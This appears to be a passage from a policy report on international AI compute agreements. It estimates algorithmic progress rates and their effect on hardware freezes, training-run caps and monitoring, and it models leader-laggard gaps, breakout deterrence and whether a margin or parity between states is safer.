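The variable k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with 12 models in total. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4x, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. The researchers are suspicious of the 20x figure but found no strong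 reason to exclude it. Tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones gave about 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, a lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. Scher measured how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. For each level of capability, he plotted the least compute any model had used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. The median trend was a 16x reduction a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. His overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

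Scher's trends range from 2x to 30,000x a year, and some rest on very few models. A commenter argued that models like Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute, had inflated the results. When Scher removed two such models, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter accepted that these models were not the main cause of the high results but still preferred the median, which is the safer figure.

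The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, because developers can distill the stronger model by using it to write training data for a smaller one or by training the smaller one to imitate it. Scher counted distilled models, while the 2025 study left them out of its main estimate. The studies also cover different periods, and the 2024 study did not cover the recent gains from post-training.

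Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review, puts the gain at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It argues that better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do. The calculations below use 3x, 6x and 16x. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon a laggard can match the leader, or how soon a small training run can produce what once took a large one. The lower rates are probably better for estimating how far the leader can advance on frozen hardware.

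### Effective compute under a freeze

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a baseline date. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, a state with physical compute C has this much after t years:

effective compute = C × a^t

If hardware is frozen and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 27-fold in three years. At 6 times a year, it grows 216-fold. In the invented example, the leader still has 10 million H100-equivalents after three years, but at the 3x rate they can do the work of 270 million running the original algorithms. The laggard's 1 million can do the work of 27 million.

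Without a deal, both states would double their hardware every year. If better algorithms also tripled the effective compute they got from each chip every year, their effective compute would grow sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years. Under a hardware freeze, effective compute would grow just as fast if algorithms improved sixfold a year. So if negotiators expect algorithms to improve threefold a year and the true rate is sixfold, a freeze leaves both states with as much effective compute as they had expected to have without an agreement.

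These figures are for training, but inference becomes more efficient too. Scher cites an estimate that better algorithms make it about 3x more efficient each year, which would let each state run 27 times as many copies of an equally capable system after three years.

A freeze might also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most improvements saved little compute. Two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

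Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1x a year, but much of it came from developers using these methods in ever larger runs. At a small scale of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20x, or 1.3x a year, which would increase effective compute only 2.3-fold in three years. The researchers conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that the largest of the past advances it reviewed needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

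This makes the 27-fold figure uncertain, but it is not a good reason to rely on the lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from very small experiments and did not test better data or post-training. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. How much a cap slows research also depends on its type. A freeze on stocks lets the leader keep testing ideas on millions of chips, while a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would prevent large tests and probably slow research more.

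### The leader's lead in time

Better algorithms help both states. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets the same spending buy a better model. The lagging state can therefore reach the leader's old level, but by then the leader's models have improved too.

The length of the delay follows from the ratio of their hardware. Suppose both use the same algorithms and put the same share, s, of their stocks into their largest training run. At time t the leader trains with effective compute of s × L × a^t. The laggard, d years later, trains with s × F × a^(t+d). The two are equal when a^d = L/F. Writing r for the ratio L/F gives:

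d = ln r / ln a

The delay in years is then:

| Hardware ratio | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 to 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 7 to 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Faster progress loosens every hardware limit, but it also shortens the leader's lead.

The table assumes that neither state adds chips. If both states' chip stocks grow by a factor of g each year, the laggard also catches up by adding chips, and the delay is ln r / ln(a × g). For the invented pair at 3x, the delay is 1.3 years without a deal and 2.1 years under a freeze. A freeze keeps the gap in chips from growing, but it makes the laggard wait longer to reach each level the leader has reached. This gives a laggard that cares about how far its models are behind another reason to reject a freeze.

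The United States and China offer a rough check on the formula. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a hardware ratio of 7 to 1 and both stocks growing 2.6-fold a year, the formula gives 11 months if algorithms improve 3x a year, nine months at 6x and six months at 16x. Their estimate matches the highest rate, which suggests that catching up is fast. But China could also be closer than its hardware implies because one of the two assumptions is wrong.

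### Unequal algorithms and unequal effort

The first assumption is that both states have the same algorithms. Pilz and colleagues note that large investors may develop methods they keep to themselves, while published models and industrial espionage help others catch up. If the laggard gets each new method six months late, its delay grows by six months. With a 10 to 1 ratio, the delay rises from 2.1 to 2.6 years at 3x growth per year, and from 0.8 to 1.3 years at 16x. The six months are therefore a larger share of the delay when progress is fast. If the laggard has better methods than the leader, the delay shrinks in the same way.

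Even when both states use the same methods, the leader may benefit more from them. Epoch AI reads the results of Gundlach and colleagues as showing that switching to the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Two developers at those scales would start with a compute ratio of 30 to 1. After both switched, matching their results with the old method would take compute in a ratio of about 124 to 1. Future improvements may not behave like this one, but a freeze at unequal levels could let the leader gain more from research that both states can read.

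The second assumption, that both states train in proportion to their hardware, is probably less accurate. If the leader uses 10% of its hardware for its largest run and the laggard uses 50%, a 10 to 1 ratio in hardware becomes 2 to 1 in training compute. At 3x a year, the delay then falls from 2.1 years to less than eight months. But the laggard would have far less hardware left for experiments and customers, so it might fall behind in research or the use of AI even while its best model stayed close to the leader's.

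### Three years under each rule

The next table applies the rules to the invented pair of states for three years, with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. Hardware and effective compute are both in millions of H100-equivalents, with effective compute measured at the original efficiency. The lead is how long after the three-year mark the laggard needs to match the leader's training at that mark, if the laggard's hardware develops as the rule allows. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the laggard can double its stock every year until it reaches its limit.

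| Rule | Hardware, leader and laggard | Effective compute, leader and laggard | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, or a floating 10 to 1 ratio | 80 and 8 | 2,160 and 216 | 1.3 |
| Freeze | 10 and 1 | 270 and 27 | 2.1 |
| Equal ceiling of 10 million | 10 and 8 | 270 and 216 | 0.1 |
| The same ceiling, laggard gets only 500,000 a year | 10 and 2.3 | 270 and 62 | 1.3 |
| Convergence on 5 million over five years | 7 and 3.4 | 189 and 92 | 0.5 |
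| Fixed ratio, 5 million to 3 million | 5 and 3 | 135 and 81 | 0.5 |
| Equal production, 1 million a year | 10.7 and 3.8 | 290 and 102 | 0.8 |
| Equal cap on training runs | 80 and 8 | 2,160 and 216 | None once both can train at the cap |
| Capability threshold | 80 and 8 | 2,160 and 216 | None once both reach the threshold |

The freeze gives the leader the longest lead in time. An equal ceiling nearly removes the lead if the laggard can get chips, but if the laggard's supply is limited, the lead is as long as it would be without a deal. The 5 to 3 ratio leaves the leader about six months ahead, which happens to be the lead in Gan's main example.

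Effective compute grows under every hardware rule. Even under the 5 to 3 ratio, which requires the largest immediate cut, the two states' combined effective compute grows to almost 20 times its starting level. If algorithms improve 6x a year, every figure for effective compute is eight times as high.

In the last two rows, the leader's advantage is that it can run more systems. A fixed training-run cap still allows better models every year. A capability threshold prevents this if the tests work and inspectors can find small training runs, which become harder to find as the compute they need falls.

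### Falling thresholds

To stop better algorithms from loosening a training cap, negotiators can lower it each year. If the cap starts at C, holding effective compute steady requires a cap of C / a^t after t years. For MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, three years of progress would require these caps. The last column gives the time that 16 H100s, the largest cluster MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would take to reach each cap at half their rated 8-bit speed, compared with about two years for the present limit:

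| Yearly gain | Cap after three years, in FLOP | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 1.1 × 10^23 | 78 days |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 16x | 2.4 × 10^20 | 4 hours |

At 6x or faster, the new cap falls below the 10^22 FLOP approval threshold in MIRI's draft. The parties would have to lower that threshold too, and monitor smaller clusters, which many more people own. Monitoring would get harder still as hardware gets cheaper. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $180,000 three years later.

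A schedule fixed in advance can also be badly wrong. If the treaty lowers the cap by a factor of three each year and algorithms become 6x more efficient each year, after three years the cap allows eight times as much effective compute as the parties intended. If the yearly gain is 16x, it allows about 150 times as much, and if the gain is 2.1x, it allows only about a third as much.

Falling caps work much better for training runs than for national chip stocks. If algorithms improve 3x a year, both states would have to switch off two-thirds of their chips every year to hold the effective compute of their stocks steady. After three years the leader would have 370,000 H100-equivalents left and the laggard 37,000. Chips don't wear out nearly that fast, so the states would be scrapping working machines that run their AI services.

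### Review dates

Scheduled reviews let the parties use the latest measurements instead of a forecast. Scher and colleagues leave room for this by allowing changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Reviews would have to be frequent, because algorithms improving 3x a year would loosen a compute cap 243-fold over five years, the term of the 1972 missile freeze. With a review every six months, the cap would loosen 1.7-fold between reviews at that rate, and 4-fold if algorithms improved 16x a year.

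The parties could also call an extra review if progress suddenly sped up. Ho and colleagues tested their 2025 method on simulated benchmark scores and found that it could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where the pace didn't change, so an alarm should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic cut.

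If every change to the cap needed both states to agree, either could block a cut. The laggard might do so because it wanted to train larger models, or the leader because its companies had already planned their next ones. A better rule would lower the cap automatically unless both states agreed to leave it unchanged. That would put pressure on whichever state wanted to delay, but it would also let one state insist on a schedule that new evidence showed to be too strict.

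### Limits on research

Restricting research would slow algorithmic progress directly. Scher and colleagues propose banning work that advances frontier AI or weakens verification, and checking compliance through means such as interviews and whistleblowers. Compliance is easier to check while few people can advance the frontier, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret program without anyone noticing.

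Limits on research would be less equal than they appear. A state that already had better unpublished methods would keep them, while the other could not legally develop its own. The laggard would also be barred from improving its algorithms, which is its main way to make up for having fewer chips. If both states stopped improving their algorithms under a 10 to 1 freeze, the time lag between them would become permanent, because the laggard could never match the leader's training.

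A cap on training runs would restrict some research on algorithms even if it had no rule about that research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement may look modest in small tests and show its value only in large ones, so researchers who cannot run large tests may overlook it. A state that secretly broke the cap could then find methods its rival had missed.

### How long compute limits stay enforceable

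In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper published in August, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He considers limits on training compute like those in MIRI's draft, and cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x a year. As dangerous models take less compute to train, developers can eventually train them on clusters too small for inspectors to find. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

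Barnett gives no date for this and says there are no clear points of no return, but figures from earlier proposals allow a rough estimate. Suppose training a dangerous system now takes 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's limit, or about eight years at a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. After 1.9 years of progress at 3x a year, the same site could train an equally capable system in one year. At 16x a year, it could do so after nine months of progress. With 16 H100s, at the speed used above, a one-year training run would become possible after 6.9 years at the slower rate or 2.7 years at the faster one. A limit could therefore stop working against a state with a secret data center long before it stopped working against small groups.

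Other changes could shorten these periods. Developers are learning to train one model across many separate sites, each of which might be small enough to escape monitoring. One response is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. Newer models also improve when they spend more compute on each answer, so a model trained below the threshold might become dangerous in use. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference too. That is a much larger task, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

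Barnett says governments would likely need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This claim fits the highest estimates of algorithmic progress better than the lowest. In six months, better algorithms loosen a cap by a factor of 1.7 if efficiency grows 3x a year, but by almost 8 if it grows 60x a year. At the lower rate, a cap with a wide safety margin could last a year or two without research limits. Barnett makes a stronger case for acting early. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could still locate scattered chips, though with difficulty.

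He recommends that governments start tracking chips now and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. He also wants chipmaking equipment to go only to countries likely to accept future verification. The United States would then have a reason to keep withholding equipment from China until China accepted inspections, and China would have a reason to demand access to the equipment as one of its terms for accepting them.

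## Whether a leader's margin or parity is safer

Some formulas, such as a freeze, keep the leader ahead, while others, such as an equal ceiling, let the laggard draw level.

Whether a leader's margin or parity is safer depends on which of three dangers is considered. One is an accident, in which a developer loses control of a powerful AI system. Another is a breakout, in which a state cheats on the agreement to get ahead. The third is domination, in which a state with a decisive lead forces its terms on the other. A rule that reduces one of these dangers can make another worse.

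### The case for a margin

A state with a comfortable lead can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also urged democracies to maintain a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV. His company, Anthropic, thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop China from evading export controls and copying American models.

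The present lead is shorter. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates it at six or seven months, and says it would be 13 or 14 if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods. The second figure draws on an Institute for Progress calculation that 16 times as much compute should give a lead of about 13 months, half of which Chinese firms recover through distillation. The evidence on distillation is thin, but if the estimate is right, it supports Kokotajlo's view that slowing the United States would also slow China. ChinaTalk expects American limits on compute or automated research to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

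A lead also gives a state time to notice cheating and respond, whereas between equals the cheater is ahead from the first day. If the laggard needs six months to catch up with a paused leader, and inspectors find its secret program after four months, the leader has two months to react.

The weakest premise in the case for a leader's margin is that the leader will spend the extra time on safety. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and a national lead does not make any of them slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, addresses this by proposing legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He would keep export controls while the United States coordinates with China on safety.

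The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that his plan asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if the controls slowed China more than the laws slowed America, but China would then bear the larger burden of a policy it had not agreed to.

### The case for parity

If an agreement keeps a state in second place, that state has a reason to break it, because doing so may be its only way to catch up. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Japan's experience with the 60% naval ratio suggests that resentment of an unequal limit can grow even while both sides comply.

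The leader has its own reason to defect. The further ahead it is, the less it has to fear from the laggard's response, and the easier it is to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Good intentions can add to the temptation, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows. Suppose a state believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Its gain from finishing first instead of second is then:

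gain = π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival)

V is the value of winning, I is the cost of the investment, and D is the damage from a catastrophe. Each π is this state's estimate of the probability that the developer's AI turns out safe. If the state gives itself a 90% chance and its rival 70%, and a catastrophe would cost ten times the value of winning, the last term alone is worth twice the value of winning. Greater potential damage therefore makes this state more eager to race. Both states can believe that their own AI is more likely to be safe.

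Under parity, each state could resume development as fast as the other, so both would be equally exposed to a breach and equally able to punish one. But the threat of punishment deters only if each side can detect a breach in time. Parity would also leave the two states in a close race if the agreement collapsed.

### Accidents in close races

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. Adding teams, or enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. A small reduction in safety can change who wins a close race, but probably not a race in which one team is far ahead.

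*Racing to the precipice* also finds that teams face greater risk when they know more about each other. This is a problem for arms control, which depends on inspections. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. According to Gan, a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examines how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. In a decisive race, even a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

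Rivals could relax if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. An equal ceiling would bring the two states close together and require them to reveal how much compute they have, so its collapse could be particularly dangerous.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. The best choice depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and how uncertain the technology is. The model has four possible situations:

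| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both states pause because a catastrophe would cost too much |
| Preemption | Both race because each fears that the other will win |
| Trust | Both prefer a mutual pause but will race if they expect the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |

When two states are near parity, each races mainly to preempt the other. A wider margin can end this race by persuading the leader to pause, but the laggard may then see a chance to overtake it and push ahead recklessly.

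The New Indian Express concludes that subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. This is only partly convincing, because the model also includes the gap as a variable. Fewer chips would reduce the laggard's chance of winning, which should weaken its reason to race. The preprint by Roussel and colleagues has not been peer reviewed, and it reduces each government's policy to a single choice between racing and pausing.

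### How fast a laggard catches up

*Agreements Have a Clock* is the most detailed model of how the gap between two states affects an agreement. Gan follows them from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader needs 18 months for this at full speed. The laggard starts six months behind and makes progress in two ways:

laggard's monthly progress = its own research + δ × the capability gap

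The second term, diffusion, covers what the laggard learns from the leader. In the example δ is 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It provides 81% of the laggard's progress at first but fades as the gap shrinks, so the laggard takes 12 months rather than six to catch up with a leader that halts.

A simpler version, in which the laggard's own research proceeds at a constant speed, shows the effect:

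catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the ratio of the laggard's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is about 3.9, the laggard takes twice the original six-month lead to catch up. A laggard that relied entirely on its own research would need only six months, because its progress would not slow.

The 12 months is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project and chose the diffusion rate to fit them. ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months supports the figure for the lag, but nobody has observed how fast a rival catches up with a leader that stops.

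The speed of a state's own research grows with the square root of its compute. Four times as much compute doubles the speed, and a 10 to 1 advantage in hardware makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every year.

Gan also uses the model to compare the risk of catastrophe when one state pauses with the risk when both do. If the first state to finish can end the danger from the other's program, the results are:

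| Policy | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both states race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and continue safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% |

A leader with a margin can get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause by pausing alone. But it cannot pause longer without losing its lead, so the largest reduction in risk requires both states to pause.

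If the laggard's program continues after the leader finishes, the risk is 94% with the leader's pause and 79% with the two-year mutual pause. A margin does little to prevent accidents in the other country unless the leader can stop them. The leader must also slow down at the right time. In one simulation, the leader's government caps the monthly risk, which slows its developers mainly toward the end. The total risk rises to 97% because the laggard catches up when the systems are most dangerous.

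These levels depend on an assumed 75% risk from one state developing at full speed, so only the comparisons are informative.

### Deterring a secret breakout

During a mutual pause, the leader's response window is the time the laggard needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. The leader has to detect a breakout within that window. Gan asks how much monitoring would deter a breakout, and whether both states would pay for it.

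In the example, each state values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The states share control equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. One state's payoffs are then:

| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances while the other waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
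| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states do better if both pause, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other state restarts and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of detection lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as for complying.

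Each state gains 1.5 from cooperation, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. At the assumed price, that buys enough monitoring to find a secret program after 18 months on average. The chance of finding it reaches 32% after 6.9 months, so the agreement holds only while the response window is at least 6.9 months.

The window starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause, because compute keeps growing. After a year of compliance, a laggard that breaks out needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years it needs 5.7. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, even though the gap in capability has not changed. Changing the assumptions moves that date:

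| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

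These numbers illustrate Gan's assumptions and do not estimate how long a real agreement would last. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

The last two rows support the argument about second place. A laggard that expects a smaller share of control gains less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout. A wider margin would give the leader more time to respond, but it would also increase the laggard's incentive to cheat if it gave the leader a larger share of control. The model does not link these two effects, so it cannot show which is stronger.

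Monitoring in this game can also deter a breakout without being likely to stop one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government worried about its survival would hardly accept that risk. To reduce it to 10% at the start of the pause, the states would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either is willing to buy.

Gan also uses a generous definition of a successful breakout, which requires only that the laggard pass the paused leader. In the example, a leader that restarts after a three-year pause still reaches the final milestone first. The result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

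*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes that a state would gain by cheating. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers a mutual pause to racing alone but will race if the other does. Gan's example becomes a trust dilemma if the risk from one state racing alone rises from 20% to more than about 34%, with the other values unchanged. Monitoring would then mainly reassure states that did not want to cheat, and a margin would matter less. The disagreement is over how dangerous each government thinks racing alone would be.

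### When the laggard has more compute

The laggard in Gan's main example is very weak, with its own research only as fast as the leader's would be on 1.7% of the leader's compute. In the next table, the laggard has more compute and still starts six months behind, but diffusion plays a smaller part. The compute figures in the first column are the squares of the research speeds in the paper, as an elasticity of one half implies.

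| Laggard's compute as a share of the leader's | Diffusion's share of initial progress | Months to catch up at the start | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | Never |

With equal compute, deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would need a response window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation could begin even with equal compute. Cheaper monitoring could therefore substitute for much of a leader's margin.

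Epoch AI estimates China's share at about 14%, which falls between the second and third rows. Based on those rows, an agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months. But the assumption about how much China learns from the United States may be too low, and the other assumptions are still uncertain.

A lead in models can make up for a smaller lead in hardware. Gan gives a formula for the case without diffusion, which shows how far ahead the leader's models must be for an agreement to hold at the start:

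| Hardware ratio | Lead required in months |
|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 2.9 |
| 4 to 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 to 1 | 7.3 |
| 5 to 3 | 8.2 |
| Equal | 11.6 |

The entries for 10 to 1 and 5 to 3 apply the formula to ratios the paper does not list. Diffusion would raise every figure because the laggard would catch up faster.

An equal ceiling would thus be easier to keep if the leader's models were almost a year ahead. But according to the earlier formula for the delay between the two states, equal hardware tends to shorten that lead, so the ceiling could become harder to enforce just as the laggard reaches it.

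If the two states are already equal in capability, a cheater passes the other at once, and no amount of monitoring can deter it. Parity is much safer, though, if small leads are worth little. In the example, cooperation never holds if a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes all 18, until month 22.8.

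The formula also determines whether the response window shrinks. Gan assumes that the states pause research but keep buying chips. If they also froze their hardware, the other values in the example imply that the laggard would need about 15 months to catch up, no matter when it broke out. This constant window is a strong argument for combining a pause with a freeze on compute. Under an equal ceiling, the laggard's hardware keeps growing and the leader's response window shrinks until the laggard reaches its limit.

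A margin helps the leader respond, but the laggard needs time to respond too. Gan assumes that the laggard has 12 months. If the laggard's response time also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. A larger hardware lead would let the leader break out faster and leave the laggard even less time. A margin can therefore make an agreement safer for Washington but less safe for Beijing.

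### Domination and the causes of war

When the danger is domination, a margin protects the leader but leaves the laggard exposed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. If China expected to lose its independence, it might risk sabotage or war to prevent it, and the margin would then have made neither state safer.

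Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether equal power between states prevents war. Balance-of-power theorists argue that it does, because neither side can expect an easy victory. A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that peace is safest when one state is clearly dominant, and that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches the leader's strength.

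Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), a statistical study of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger. This gives the second view some support. But weak states may avoid war by giving in to strong ones, which is the domination that a laggard fears.

The record is also a poor guide to AI because states usually compare armies and economies, which change over years, whereas a lead in AI might change in months. The Cold War is a closer comparison because each side had weapons that could destroy the other, but it is a single case. It also suggests that rough equality is safest when each side could still retaliate after an attack. Equal compute does not guarantee the ability to retaliate, since a state that completed a much more powerful system first might be able to disable its rival's data centers.

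The change from inequality to parity may be more dangerous than either. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that a state expecting to become weaker may prefer to fight now, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. A convergence schedule creates this kind of shift in power. The leader knows when its advantage will end and may act before then. Tying each step to an inspection would reduce this risk too.

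### Hardware-based guarantees of a balance of power

States might avoid part of the choice between a margin and parity if AI chips enforced the limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting each AI chip with a separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could provide evidence of what the chip had done and restrict what it could do later. The proposed uses include balance-of-power guarantees, which would help stop one state from gaining a decisive advantage over another.

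Under one version, the chips follow agreed rules. Designated approvers must all agree to any change, so each approving state has a veto. Updates expire after a limited time, and the chips have baseline rules to fall back on.

Suppose the rules bar training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and the limit can rise only if both governments sign the change. The leader could still run more copies of existing systems, but it could not use its extra chips for a larger training run unless it got around the limit. The laggard would therefore have much less reason to fear a sudden breakout.

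As with any limit that needs joint consent to change, the default that applies when the states disagree matters as much as the veto. A strict default favors the state that wants to slow down, and a permissive one favors the state that wants to race. Negotiators would have to agree on the default before installing the chips, because afterward one state would benefit from a deadlock.

Neither government would easily accept a device that let its rival control its computers. Aarne and Petrie warn that flaws in a chip's licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. They suggest giving each chip two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work, though a faulty or sabotaged processor might still shut the chip down. The second processor might raise the overhead from 5% to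 10% of the chip's cost, but these figures are only illustrative.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that factories produced the processors correctly. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if 1,000 were compromised, and a 99% chance if 5,000 were. This protects well against a breakout that needs many chips, but does little against model theft, which may require only one compromised device.

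The chips each state already owns would lack these processors, and the leader owns far more of those chips. Until the leader had replaced them or put them under close inspection, it would still be much better placed than the laggard to break out of the agreement.

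## Equal and proportional shares as fair or obvious choices

After two states have ruled out the limits they consider unsafe, many will remain that both prefer to no agreement. Suppose the leader and the laggard decide to hold no more than 4 million H100-equivalents between them. They may have safety reasons to avoid extreme divisions, but those reasons are unlikely to favor 3 million and 1 million over 2.9 million and 1.1 million. They still have to choose a division, and negotiators often choose one that looks fair or just obvious.

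### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling calls such a division a focal point, a solution that stands out among many workable ones, so each side expects the other to expect it. According to the American Economic Association, when he asked students how they would meet a stranger in New York without being able to communicate, many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon.

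Schelling also tried problems in which the players' interests conflicted. In one, 40 people each had a partner and claimed part of $100. If the two partners' claims added up to more than $100, both would get nothing. Thirty-six people claimed exactly $50. In another, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a tax bill of $25 without talking. Twelve of the 16 players chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most players chose an equal split instead.

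These samples were small and informal, and real negotiators can talk to each other. Schelling argues that focal points probably matter less when they do, but still matter because each side has to guess where the other will stop conceding. Negotiators therefore need a reason to stop at one position rather than another. One who retreats from 60% to 50% can plausibly stay there, but one who retreats to 49% looks ready to keep going.

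Equal limits are an obvious choice, and so is a freeze, since each state keeps what it has. Round ratios such as 2 to 1, or the naval powers' 5 to 5 to 3, are weaker focal points but still easier to defend than nearby ratios. A ratio of 3.7 to 1 is hard to defend because 3.6 and 3.8 are just as good. It could hold only if it came from a formula that both sides accepted, in which case they would be defending the formula.

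The status quo is harder to see for compute than for a border. A freeze is an obvious principle, but estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute differ so much that there is no obvious number to set it at.

A focal point may also favor one side. Schelling's example is the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, whose members considered many formulas for sharing its costs and settled on 1% of gross national product. That was the simplest formula and also the one the United States preferred.

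### Dividing a total cap

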